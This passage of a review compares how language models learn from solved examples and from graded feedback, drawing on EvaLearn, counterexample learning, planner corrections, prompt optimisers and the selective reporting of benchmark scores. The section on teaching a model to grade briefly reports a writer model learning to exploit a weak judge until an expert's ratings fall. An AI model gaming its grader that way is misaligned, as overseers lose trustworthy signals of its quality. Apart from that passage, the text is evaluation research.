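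Dou and colleagues treat such reversals as evidence that learning ability is separate from the ability ordinary tests measure. But o3-mini also overtakes R1 without feedback, leading by 18.1 points with three fixed examples in the prompt and by 11.8 with the answer key. Much of the difference may therefore come from how the two models handle any solved problems in the prompt. R1 handles them badly, like the reasoning models that did worse with examples in *Absurd World*.

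The rest of the ranking changes less. The same three models are at the top in every setting, DeepSeek-V3 stays fourth, and Qwen2.5-32B stays last. In the middle, both versions of Claude start behind GPT-4o and Doubao-1.5-Pro but overtake them with feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes from 4.2 points behind GPT-4o to 2.9 points ahead.

### Differences between the tasks

Averaging the nine models' scores for each task type gives the following percentages.

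| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Answer key | Graded feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 61.7 | 58.9 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Logical reasoning | 23.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Sequential reasoning | 48.2 | 49.5 | 45.9 | 48.2 |
| Classification | 71.1 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| Extraction | 45.5 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.6 |
| Summarization | 78.0 | 72.5 | 75.3 | 76.4 |

Mathematics is the only task in which feedback clearly improved on zero-shot prompting. Seven of the nine models gained, including GPT-4o by 18.0 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 15.6. Dou and colleagues suggest that feedback helps because mathematics has clear solution steps, so it can identify where a mistake occurred and the model can learn a method. But the answer key accounts for more than half of the average gain. GPT-4o rose from 43.3% to 56.3% with the key alone, and feedback added another 5 points. Since the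 keys in mathematics are long, the models may have benefited mainly from reading solutions to similar problems.

Feedback made no difference on average in sequential reasoning, although the same explanation should apply there, since the task also has clear steps and long standard answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 16.3 points, while Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro lost 17.8. Whether feedback helps in this task depends more on the model than on how clear the steps are.

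In summarization, feedback lowered the scores of seven models. Dou and colleagues think that this task relies on abilities learned in training, and that the earlier problems can interfere with them. The length of the prompt might also matter. A summarization problem and its standard answer average about 1,180 words together, so by the seventh problem the prompt contains over 7,000 words of earlier problems and answers, not counting the rubrics. Length can't be the whole explanation, because three fixed examples lowered the average score further than six or fewer earlier problems did. With feedback, o3-mini's score rose from 65.0% to 75.9%.

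Overall scores mostly reflect logical reasoning, which accounts for 56% of the answers in the two sequential settings and about 70% of feedback's average advantage over the answer key. In logical reasoning, o3-mini scored 45.8% zero-shot, 53.1% with the key and 59.9% with feedback, while R1 fell from 41.7% zero-shot to 31.4% with the key and 29.6% with feedback. If each task had the same number of problems, the two models' overall scores with feedback would have been closer.

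### What feedback adds to the answer key

The feedback prompt is the answer-key prompt plus the rubric and the judge's evaluation of the model's answer. The rubric is not feedback on anything the model did, since it would be the same if the model had given a different answer or none.

For a problem with a single correct answer, annotators wrote the rubric as a short summary of the standard answer, so the model receives the answer twice. For a problem with several acceptable answers, the rubric lists the conditions an answer must meet. That list can show the model what the grader will require next time.

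Some rubrics also contain a full solution. In one maze problem, the model starts at square (3, 1) of a 12 × 12 grid and follows a series of directions to the exit. The rubric gives the position after every movement, from (3, 5) to the exit at (7, 12), and includes a warning not to turn around after hitting a wall unless directed to. A model that reads this before the next maze has a worked example and a list of pitfalls, even if the judge's evaluation contains only a score.

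Feedback's average advantage over the answer key was 2.3 to 2.9 points in the three reasoning tasks, 1.1 points in summarization, and less in classification and extraction. If models mainly used rubrics to learn the grader's standards, feedback should help most in open-ended tasks such as summarization. The results therefore make it more likely that the models benefited from extra explanation of the solutions or from the evaluations of their own answers. However, the differences between tasks are too small to be conclusive, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

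Similarity between problems also complicates the comparison of few-shot prompts with the sequential settings. Both sequential settings provide three earlier problems on average (none for the first, six for the last), the same number as the few-shot prompt. But the few-shot examples are the same for a whole task type, whereas a sequence can consist of close variants. One printed sequence contains a sliding puzzle on a 4 × 4 grid and another on a 6 × 6 grid. A few-shot prompt for a sliding puzzle could contain three logic problems of quite different kinds. Feedback beat few-shot examples for eight of the nine models, but this may be because the problems in a sequence were more similar.

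The first problem in each sequence works in the opposite direction, making any effect look smaller, because the model has not yet seen any earlier problems. These first problems account for one-seventh of the answers in both sequential settings. If the answers to them are as accurate as zero-shot ones, o3-mini's gain of 10.5 points corresponds to about 12 points on the six problems where it had feedback, and feedback's average advantage over the answer key rises from 2.2 points to 2.6.

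The unequal sets of problems matter less. Even if R1 had solved all 18 problems that the few-shot test left out, removing them would have lowered its score by only 1.3 points, but the score fell by 13.8. Some problems appear in the sequences more often than others, which could distort comparisons with zero-shot scores but not the comparison between feedback and the answer key, because both use the same sequences. Dou and colleagues could correct the zero-shot comparisons by counting each zero-shot result as many times as its problem appears in the sequences.

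### Two printed examples of learning

*EvaLearn* includes two cases as evidence that models use earlier judgements. In the first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the maze above. Zero-shot, it tracked its position correctly until the end, when it turned right while facing west and went south instead of north. With feedback on two earlier problems, it first defined its directions, then stated which way it was facing after each turn and reached the correct exit.

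This looks like learning, because stating the direction at every turn would prevent the first mistake. But it is only one pair of answers, and the same model might have solved the maze on a second zero-shot attempt. If the earlier rubrics were as detailed as this one, Claude may also have picked up the habit from them rather than from comments on its work.

The other case is a 4 × 4 sliding puzzle that DeepSeek-R1 attempted after seeing the answer to a similar one. In its reasoning, R1 tries several approaches, notes that they don't work, recalls that the previous answer had several moves up followed by right and down, and guesses that a similar pattern applies. Dou and colleagues say this demonstrates "genuine experiential learning capability", but it reads more like giving up.

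R1's final answer is up three times, right, down three times, right, and up three times. The paper gives exactly these moves as the standard answer to another sliding puzzle, but they don't solve this one. The movable symbol starts in the third row, so the third move up would take it off the grid. R1's output mentions this problem and describes a move to the left, but still gives the move as "up". Its final grid doesn't match the goal either. From the starting position that R1 describes, a legal solution takes nine moves: down, left, up three times, right, and down three times.

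So R1 carried over the answer to a different problem. Similar errors could help explain why solved problems lowered its score so much in logical reasoning, though a single case can't show how often they happened.

### How much could be chance

Dou and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. For a score near 50%, the standard error with 648 independent problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{648}} \approx 0.020$$

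or 2 percentage points. With 1,274 answers, the formula gives 1.4 points, but this is too optimistic because most problems appear more than once and the answers in a sequence share much of their context. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points. It may be somewhat smaller when both settings use the same problems, since a hard problem then lowers both scores.

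o3-mini's gain and R1's loss with feedback, relative to zero-shot, are both more than three times that error, so they are very unlikely to be chance. The gaps between feedback and the answer key are much less certain. The four largest, between 4.4 and 5.1 points, are around two standard errors each. The other five, including both cases in which the key did better, could easily be noise.

Seven wins out of nine is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If feedback and the key were equally good, each model would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

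$$\frac{2\,(36 + 9 + 1)}{2^9} = \frac{92}{512} \approx 0.18$$

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get seven, eight and nine wins. This calculation, a sign test, ignores the size of the gaps. A t-test, which uses their size, gives a probability of about 0.05. Both tests treat the nine models as independent, but the models come from only five developers, and two are the same Claude model with different settings. The feedback prompt therefore probably has an advantage, but the evidence is not firm.

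The judge's errors add further uncertainty. If it is wrong about 5% of the time, a prompt with six earlier evaluations has about a 26% chance of containing at least one false verdict. The prompt also contains the standard answer, which limits the harm, but if a verdict contradicts that answer, the model may not be able to tell which is correct.

### A cleaner experiment

To find out whether feedback itself helps, a tester could give every model the same sequences of problems and add one kind of information at a time to the earlier problems.

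| What the model sees of each earlier problem | What a gain over the previous row would suggest |
|---|---|
| The question only | Seeing more problems of this kind helps |
| The question and the standard answer | Solutions to related problems help |
| The same, plus the rubric | Grading standards or extra steps help |
| The same, plus the model's own answer | Comparing its own attempt with the solution helps |
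| The same, plus the judge's evaluation | Graded feedback helps beyond all of this |

The tester would leave the first problem in each sequence out of the score. *EvaLearn* already includes a measure of accuracy after a "warmup" of K problems, so setting K to 1 would be enough. The first problems would still be useful for measuring noise, because no model has seen any earlier material at that point and the settings should differ only by chance.

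A further control would show the model another model's answers to the same problems, along with evaluations of them, in place of the evaluations of its own answers. If this worked just as well, the benefit would come from seeing marked work in general rather than from seeing the model's own mistakes marked. This comparison matters most for the claim that feedback can supply what a particular attempt lacked.

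Such an experiment would also need more data. If two settings gave different results on a fifth of the problems, a tester would need about 4,000 scored answers per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Each pass through the sequences yields 182 × 6 = 1,092 answers when the first problem in each sequence is left out, so the tester would need about four passes. Repeating the same problems would reduce only the randomness in the models' answers, not the uncertainty about how they would do on other problems. The cost would be modest, since Dou and colleagues spent about $4,357 on all nine models and four settings.

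*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's ability to learn into three parts, only one of which is learning from an instructor's explicit guidance. A benchmark that combines solutions, grading criteria and comments in one prompt can't show which of these parts a model is good at.

Searches turned up no repeat of the comparison on models from 2026. A repeat should use the original Chinese rubrics, as *EvaLearn*'s code repository strongly recommends, because the published results depend on them and the English versions are machine translations. *EdgeBench*, a newer benchmark also from ByteDance Seed, tests how agents learn from their environment in 134 tasks, but it does not repeat the comparison.

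## Other experiments that compare examples with feedback

EvaLearn's feedback prompt contained everything in the answer-key prompt and more, so comparing the two couldn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Experiments on other tasks have similar problems. In most of them, one condition gets more information than the other, and in several, the tester uses feedback to choose the examples.

### Teaching a task interactively

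*Show or Tell?*, a 2025 workshop paper, compares few-shot prompts with interactive lessons. The tasks combine simple symbolic operations into longer ones, much like taking the largest number in each of several lists and adding the results. In a lesson, a teacher describes the task and may demonstrate it. The model then attempts the task, can ask questions, and gets the teacher's comments. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Lessons often worked better than few-shot prompts, especially for the more capable models.

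The teacher's comments only reminded the model of rules it had broken, without pointing out or correcting the mistake. These reminders improved generalisation, plausibly because a rule such as "take the largest number, not the first" also applies to the next problem, whereas a correction is mainly about the current one.

Besides feedback, a lesson includes a description of the task and answers to the model's questions, so its advantage over examples may not come from the feedback alone.

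### Examples that expose a mistake

Testers usually choose few-shot examples before they know what the model will get wrong. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, tested examples chosen in response to the model's errors. The model had to infer a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. For example, ab(ab)* describes "ab" repeated one or more times, because the star means "any number of copies, including none". The model saw strings labelled 1 if they belonged to the set and 0 if they didn't.

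Suppose a model is told that ab and abab belong to the set and that a does not. It proposes "anything that starts with a and ends with b", which fits all three. The random string bb, labelled 0, wouldn't help, because the proposal already excludes it. But a teacher who knows the correct expression can pick aab, labelled 0, which the proposal wrongly includes.

A string like aab is called a counterexample. It is a demonstration, because it is a correctly labelled example that could appear in any few-shot prompt. It is also feedback, because the teacher chose it in response to the model's proposal and it shows a case where the proposal fails.

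Random strings become less useful as the proposal improves, while a counterexample always exposes an error. If the proposal misclassifies one string in 10,000, even 3,000 random strings have only a 26% chance of exposing an error.

Liu and colleagues measured difficulty partly by how deeply the stars are nested. At the hardest level, with four nested stars, they ran each method 63 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model found the right expression in 2 runs (3.2%) with random strings and in 15 (23.8%) with counterexamples. Adding an agent workflow to the counterexamples raised this to 24 (38.1%). In the workflow, the model also saw its previous proposal and reasoning, explained what had gone wrong, and could repair expressions that were invalid or didn't fit the strings.

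All three methods had about the same limit on the number of examples. The random method used up to 3,000 strings. The other two started with at most 8 and added up to 250 counterexamples in each of up to 12 rounds, for a maximum of about 3,000. But equal numbers of examples did not contain equal amounts of information, because one counterexample could stand for many strings. Liu and colleagues call these clustered counterexamples. In the problem above, a[ac]b would cover both aab and acb, and a pattern with ten such choices would cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings.

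Some smaller experiments in the same paper help separate these effects. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, with 21 runs in each cell.

| What the model received | One star deep | Two deep | Three deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 52.4 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| Counterexamples, one string each | 85.7 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Clustered counterexamples | 85.7 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Clustered counterexamples and the agent workflow | 100.0 | 85.7 | 76.2 |

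Across the three levels, choosing strings that the model got wrong raised the number of successes from 18 to 34 out of 63. Clustering raised it to 46, and the workflow raised it to 55. The comparison between the first two rows is imperfect because only the random-string prompt told the model to prefer simple expressions, but that instruction made little difference elsewhere.

In the two middle rows, the prompt listed labelled strings but not the model's previous proposal, so the feedback reached the model only through the choice of examples. To find out whether it matters that the mistakes are the model's own, a tester could give it counterexamples to another model's proposals.

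In one variant, the model proposed ten expressions at once in each repair round, and a program kept the one that fitted best. This did no better than clustered counterexamples without the workflow.

A stronger model depended less on the counterexamples. Given random strings, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 71.4% of the problems with stars nested two deep, compared with 14.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Counterexamples and the workflow raised GPT-5.4's score to 95.2%. It had less room to improve, but it evidently inferred much more from the same kind of random data.

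### Correcting a single step

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, corrected individual steps of a plan, whereas a counterexample shows that a whole proposal fails. In their simplest task, a model plans a route through an 8 × 8 grid with two rooms and a doorway. Models often plan routes through walls even when the prompt includes a map.

Kumar and Cohen had the model write its plan as a series of small questions and answers, such as which moves are possible from square (3, 4). A simulator checked the answers in order and found the first wrong one. They added the correct answer, such as "north and south" for that question, to the prompt used for later problems. They corrected only the first error in each attempt, because one illegal move makes every later position wrong.

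They compared this method with a prompt that contained complete solutions to similar problems. The table gives the percentage of 100 test problems that DeepSeek-V3 solved. The middle column shows the effect of the question-and-answer format before any corrections.

| Task | Complete solutions, 20,000 characters | New format, no corrections | New format, corrections from 60 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
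| 8 × 8 grid | 9 | 33 | 89 |
| 10 × 10 maze | 4 | 16 | 21 |
| Sokoban layout without boxes | 10 | 17 | 49 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 15 | 13 | 20 |
| BlocksWorld (restacking blocks) | 32 | 48 | 66 |

On the 8 × 8 grid, the corrections took up about 2,000 characters, a tenth of the length of the complete solutions. Of the 80-point difference between the two methods, the corrections themselves added 56 points and the format added the other 24.

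Kumar and Cohen's analysis of prompt length gives less extreme figures: 20,000 characters of complete solutions reached 16%, and 7,000 characters of corrections reached 63%. The 63% matches the result of a version of the method that received no map. Corrections have a large advantage in both sets of figures, but prompt length doesn't account for the simulator they require to check every step of the training attempts.

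Without a map, the model could avoid the walls reliably only if something else in the prompt described them. The result without a map therefore suggests that the training and test problems shared the same walls, and that the corrections supplied facts about the tested grid. When the prompt included the map, the model already had those facts, and the corrections put them in a form it could use.

Corrections improved results by 5 points in the maze and 7 in Sokoban, which could be chance with 100 problems. In Sokoban, they raised the share of legal plans from 19% to 46%, but most of the legal plans still didn't reach the goal. The model got better at avoiding illegal moves, but not much better at choosing among legal ones.

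Other models gained more in the maze, in a test with up to 120 training problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 10% to 74%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 1% to 39%. In *Show or Tell?*, the more capable models also benefited most from teaching.

Feedback during the test helped much less. DeepSeek-V3 solved 41% of the 8 × 8 problems with a method that alternates reasoning and moves, and 45% when a verifier also checked each proposed move. The verifier addressed one error at a time, whereas the accumulated corrections described many squares before the model began. The two methods also used different prompt formats, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of timing alone.

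### Wrong answers beside right ones

*In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called LEAP. The researchers had a model produce wrong answers to the problems in its few-shot prompt, compare them with the correct answers, and write general principles for avoiding such errors. They then added these principles to the original examples when prompting the model with new questions. GPT-4 scored 7.5% higher with LEAP than with ordinary few-shot prompting on DROP, a reading comprehension test, and 3.3% higher on HotpotQA.

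Both methods used the same labelled examples, so LEAP had no advantage in data. However, it used extra computation to produce and analyse the mistakes, and its final prompt was longer.

*No Need for Explanations* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) found that models did better on mathematical problems when they saw wrong and right answers side by side than when the prompt also explained each mistake. Apparently the models could work out the difference without an explanation. Explanations written for one problem may also distract the model from the next, as worked examples sometimes do.

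These two results don't directly contradict each other, because LEAP's principles are general advice drawn from several mistakes, while the explanations that Alazraki and colleagues removed were about particular wrong answers.

### Choosing examples or rewriting instructions

A prompt optimiser is a program that tries many prompts for a task and keeps those that score well. Some choose which examples to include, while others rewrite the instructions, often by having a language model read failed attempts and suggest changes.

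*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on more than 20 tasks, using Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The methods for rewriting instructions included ProTeGi, which collects the model's wrong answers, has a stronger model criticise them, and revises the instructions in response to the criticisms. The examples were the tested model's own correct solutions. The simplest way of choosing them was random search, which tries random combinations and keeps the one that scores best on a validation set (problems reserved for such choices).

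Wan and colleagues found that well-chosen examples with the plain instruction "Let's think step by step" outperformed optimised instructions with randomly chosen examples, and that optimising both worked best. They limited each instruction method to 32 prompt evaluations and describe the budget for the combined methods as similar.

They also noticed that the instruction methods, which were supposed to avoid examples, sometimes wrote examples into the instructions, and that these examples contributed more to the score than the rest of the text.

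A year later, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported a result that seems to suggest the opposite. Its optimiser, also called GEPA, starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few training problems. A language model then reads the reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages or failed rubric items, and revises the instructions. If the new prompt scores better on the same problems, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a validation set. It then revises prompts that do best on at least one validation problem, even if their average is lower, so that it doesn't lose a useful idea too early.

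Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, which optimises instructions and examples together. They tested both on six tasks with Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA raised scores by 13% overall and MIPROv2 by 5.6%. The paper's abstract reports a lead of over 10% for GEPA, but these figures differ by only 7.4 percentage points.

The comparison doesn't show that feedback is better than examples, because MIPROv2 doesn't use examples alone. The two methods may also get different amounts of information from the same number of test runs. GEPA is designed to use a grader's text as well as its score, and a compiler's error message can contain much more information than a score of zero.

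GEPA's prompts also contain examples. Agrawal and colleagues print a prompt for a system that searches for documents in two stages. It contains general advice to look for information missing from the first stage, illustrated with the query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which is close to a worked example.

Sometimes the lessons are too specific. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tests GEPA on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first group of tasks and to 195 after the second. Most of the added text was lessons about named tasks, and some details appeared to come directly from the training problems. This fits the paper's finding that learning from earlier tasks harmed performance on later ones (negative transfer).

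One version of the regular-expression prompt also included a strategy from GEPA. Liu and colleagues found that adding the strategy raised the number of successful runs from 29 to 34 out of 63. Three of the five extra successes were at the easiest of the three levels.

Wan and colleagues' results and GEPA's are therefore compatible. Both studies measure how well the model does on labelled problems, but they differ in whether the optimiser uses these measurements to select successful solutions or to write advice about failures. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and budgets. Each of Wan and colleagues' 32 evaluations covers a whole validation set, while Agrawal and colleagues count every attempt at a problem separately, so the published budgets aren't directly comparable.

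### Teaching a model to grade

Examples and written advice can also help a judge model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with another copy of Qwen3-8B as the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and judged plans for AI alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert.

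Training on a weak judge's scores works only up to a point. The writer learns to produce what the judge likes, and eventually the expert's scores start to fall. Ye and Benton measured how far training got before this happened as a share of the improvement possible with the expert's own scores:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{expert score reached} - \text{starting score}}{\text{best achievable score} - \text{starting score}}$$

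For stories, the best achievable improvement was 39 points on a 100-point scale. With an ordinary grading prompt, the writer gained about 3 of those points, or 8%.

Ye and Benton tried to improve the weak judge's prompt in two ways, by adding five complete gradings by the expert model or by adding a rubric. To write the rubric, the expert read ten stories along with its own gradings and the weak judge's. Because these showed where the weak judge went wrong, the rubric was partly feedback on the judge's mistakes.

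For stories, rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap, or about 14 points. The five examples were largely ineffective, and the writer learned more quickly to exploit a judge that used them. For the research plans, rubrics also recovered about 35%, but the ordinary grading prompt recovered 39%, so neither method helped.

The comparison was unequal in two ways. The rubrics drew on ten graded stories instead of five, and a stronger model had already turned those stories into general guidance, which the weak judge would have had to work out from the examples.

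The result reversed when Ye and Benton gave the judge a separate prompt for each story topic, based on two, four or six expert gradings. Examples now recovered about 35% of the gap, while rubrics produced little improvement. Neither helped with the research plans. The examples probably did better because they now concerned the same topic as the story being judged, so the judge could compare the stories directly. The rubrics may have helped little because they were based on so few stories.

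Ye and Benton also used feedback from the expert, a much stronger model, to optimise the writer's prompt with a method like GEPA, without changing the writer's weights. This did not improve the stories, and it recovered 25% of the gap for research plans.

### When feedback depends on examples

*HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark of difficult planning and design problems, varies both the number of examples and the number of feedback rounds. A model writes a program, which the benchmark runs on a few small demonstration cases. The model then receives any errors, whether the solutions were valid, and how well they met the problem's objective, and revises the program. The final score comes from larger, unseen cases.

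The score combines yield Y, the share of cases with a legal solution, and quality Q, which compares the cost of those solutions with an expert's:

$$\mathrm{QYI} = \frac{2QY}{Q + Y}$$

A score of 1 means the program solves every case at least as well as the expert. A program that solves half the cases at expert level and fails on the rest scores 0.67.

One experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a problem in which vehicles must collect and deliver goods within set times.

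| Demonstration cases | Feedback rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.283 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.235 |

Ten rounds without demonstration cases gave the same score as one round with five cases, and the full combination scored much higher. The demonstration cases are used to test the program, so removing them also removes most of the information the feedback could contain. The higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that examples and feedback reinforce each other. The table covers only one model and one problem, and it gives little evidence of whether solved examples would have helped, since these cases aren't solved examples in the usual sense.

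Another experiment in *HeuriGym* supports the value of feedback more directly. Three evolutionary methods, which generate and recombine many candidate programs, each produced hundreds of candidates with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored about 0.45 across the benchmark, while the same model scored 0.62 in the ordinary feedback loop. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the methods not using error messages and the results of checks. As with blind retries, making many attempts did not make up for the missing feedback, although these methods also handled the context differently.

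### Why the results differ

Feedback helped most when the next attempt depended on the same facts as the last one. In the regular-expression task, the model keeps revising its answer to one problem, so every counterexample remains relevant. In the grid, the walls are apparently the same in every problem. EvaLearn's problems changed at every step, and feedback beat the answer key by only about 2 points on average. On Terminal-Bench, lessons about particular tasks may even have hurt performance. How much the problems have in common seems to matter more than whether the information comes as an example or a comment.

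The quality of the examples explains another part of the disagreement. Feedback easily outperformed examples that were random strings or solutions that Kumar and Cohen retrieved because their start and goal were similar. Examples did better in Wan and colleagues' experiments, where the optimiser had tested combinations of examples and kept the best. The optimiser chose them by measuring the model's answers, so the selected examples were themselves a product of feedback. None of these experiments compares feedback with equally informative examples chosen without looking at the model's performance.

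Stronger models did not consistently gain more from feedback. More capable models gained more from interactive teaching and from corrections in the maze, but GPT-5.4 gained less from counterexamples than gpt-oss-120b did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 10% in the maze, so it had a lot of room to improve, whereas GPT-5.4 could already solve most of the regular-expression problems with random strings. A gain in points therefore reflects both how well a model uses feedback and how much room it has to improve.

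## Reporting a score together with the setting that produced it

Most of the experiments described so far produced several scores for the same model. A benchmark table usually lists one score per model, and the setting determines what a reader can conclude from it. People use such scores to answer three different questions.

| Question | Setting | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do unaided? | Zero-shot, with instructions that state the task and the answer format | The score |
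| How well does it adapt after examples or corrections? | Few-shot examples, an answer key or feedback on earlier problems, followed by new problems | The score and its difference from the zero-shot score |
| What does it achieve with a grader beside it? | Feedback on the tested problem, followed by a retry | The scores before and after feedback, as the joint result of model and grader |

Measuring adaptation requires a score without examples as well as one with them, because a model can do well on a few-shot test without needing the examples. If one model goes from 78% to 80% with examples and another goes from 40% to 65%, the first is better at the task, but the second improved more with the examples.

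Some settings are harder to classify. A model that criticises its own draft without an answer key is still unaided because it receives no new information, although it uses more computation. Examples that only show the answer format serve as instructions, so a score obtained with them is closer to unaided performance than to adaptation.

A score obtained with a grader predicts performance in ordinary use only if users have a similar grader. A programmer with a good set of tests has one, but someone asking about a medical symptom usually doesn't.

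The best model in one setting may not be the best in another. In EvaLearn, DeepSeek-R1 narrowly led o3-mini without help but trailed it by 18 points with graded feedback.

### The bias from reporting the best setting

Suppose a tester runs a model in four settings, with 650 problems in each, and the model's true accuracy is 50% in all four. As with EvaLearn's 648 problems, the standard error σ of each score is about 2 percentage points (0.0196). Some scores will land above 50% and some below, and there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one lands above. If the errors are independent, the highest of four scores is on average 1.03 standard errors above the true value:

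$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of four}] \approx 0.5 + 1.03 \times 0.0196 \approx 0.52$$

A tester who reports only the best setting will therefore report about 52% on average, although no setting has a true accuracy above 50%. The bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of problems. The table shows the average best score, in per cent, when the true accuracy is 50% for every setting.

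| Settings tried | 30 problems | 225 problems | 650 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 55.2 | 51.9 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 59.4 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| 10 | 64.0 | 55.1 | 53.0 |

The 30-problem column matters because AIME, a popular mathematics test, has only 30 problems a year. If one developer reports the best of four settings on such a test and another reports a single setting chosen in advance, the scores of two equally good models will differ by 9 points on average, even though both developers reported their runs accurately.

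Choosing the setting on separate problems removes the bias. The tester compares the four settings on one set of problems, then runs only the winner on a fresh set. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the winner's expected score on the fresh problems is its true accuracy, 50%. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and reporting AI evaluations, suggests a similar split between tests that track progress during development and tests reserved for the finished model.

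When problems are limited, using separate ones to choose a setting and to score it makes the scores less precise. If the tester uses 150 of the 650 problems to choose a setting and the other 500 to score it, the standard error of the final score rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 points. But each score in the choosing stage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the tester can easily pick a setting that is slightly worse than another. In that case, the final score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting but understates what the model could do in the best setting.

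Using the same problems in every setting also helps, though it doesn't remove the bias entirely. Part of the error in a score comes from the selection of problems. If the 650 problems happen to be easy, all four scores rise together, which doesn't affect which one is highest. Only the errors that differ between settings inflate the best score. If any two of the scores have correlation ρ, the expected best score is

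$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of four}] \approx 0.5 + 1.03\,\sigma\sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

The average best score is 51.4% with ρ = 0.5 and 50.9% with ρ = 0.8. The correlation depends on how consistently the model answers. If it always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the others, in every setting, the four scores are identical and there is no bias. If it has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, testing all the settings on the same problems makes no difference and the average best score is still 52%.

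### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

Differences between settings can also be real and much larger than this bias. A well-known example involves MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, gives scores for Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-4 in two settings. One used five solved examples, and the other, labelled "CoT@32", used 32 samples with written-out reasoning for each question.

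| Model | Five examples | CoT@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points with five examples, and Ultra leads by about the same amount with CoT@32. MMLU has around 14,000 test questions, so neither lead is likely to be sampling error. Comparing Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4%, the score OpenAI had published, gives Ultra a lead of 3.6 points, but much of that comes from the change of setting.

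The same table mixes settings for other models. It lists Gemini Pro, a smaller model, at 79.1% with eight samples per question, ahead of Claude 2 (78.5%), Google's older PaLM 2-L (78.4%) and Grok 1 (73.0%), which were each given five examples and answered once. With five examples, Pro scored 71.8%, below all three.

Google labelled every score with its setting, so a careful reader could work all of this out. But it is easy to leave out the labels when copying the numbers.

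### Aider's two pass rates

The developer of Aider, a programming assistant, publishes a leaderboard of how well models edit code with it. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the benchmark as 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages. If a model's first solution fails, the model receives the errors from the exercise's unit tests (small programs that check the code) and tries once more. The leaderboard ranks models by their pass rate after the second attempt.

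Aider also publishes the pass rate after the first attempt, which measures how the model performs without a grader. The table gives both pass rates, in per cent, for some of the models. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of first-attempt failures that the model then fixed. The leaderboard was last updated in November 2025, so it includes no models from 2026.

| Model and setting | First attempt | After test results | Failures fixed |
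|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 52.0 | 88.0 | 75 |
| o3-pro, high effort | 43.6 | 84.9 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32,000 thinking tokens | 46.2 | 83.1 | 69 |
| Grok 4, high effort | 40.9 | 79.6 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning | 39.6 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4, 32,000 thinking tokens | 37.3 | 72.0 | 55 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 19.6 | 72.0 | 65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 15.6 | 12 |

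Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini tie on the ranking, with 162 exercises solved each. On the first attempt, Opus solved 84 and o4-mini solved 44. Opus is the better choice for someone who wants code that works immediately, but these figures give someone with a good set of tests no reason to prefer it, particularly as the o4-mini run cost $20 and the Opus run $66.

It isn't clear why o4-mini started so low. It produced badly formatted edits on 21 exercises and Opus on 6, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of 40. The test errors may also have supplied requirements that the instructions left out, such as the exact wording of an error message, and Opus may have been better at guessing them.

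The share of failures fixed measures adaptation imperfectly. Models that solve more exercises at first have harder ones left to fix. The leaderboard also has no second attempt without test results, so the gain includes any improvement that an extra try alone would have produced.

The rows also differ in reasoning effort and edit format. GPT-5 finished with 81.3% at low effort, 86.7% at medium and 88.0% at high. One row combines two models, with o3 planning the changes and GPT-4.1 making them. Aider lists these choices in each row, along with the command for running it with that model.

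### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

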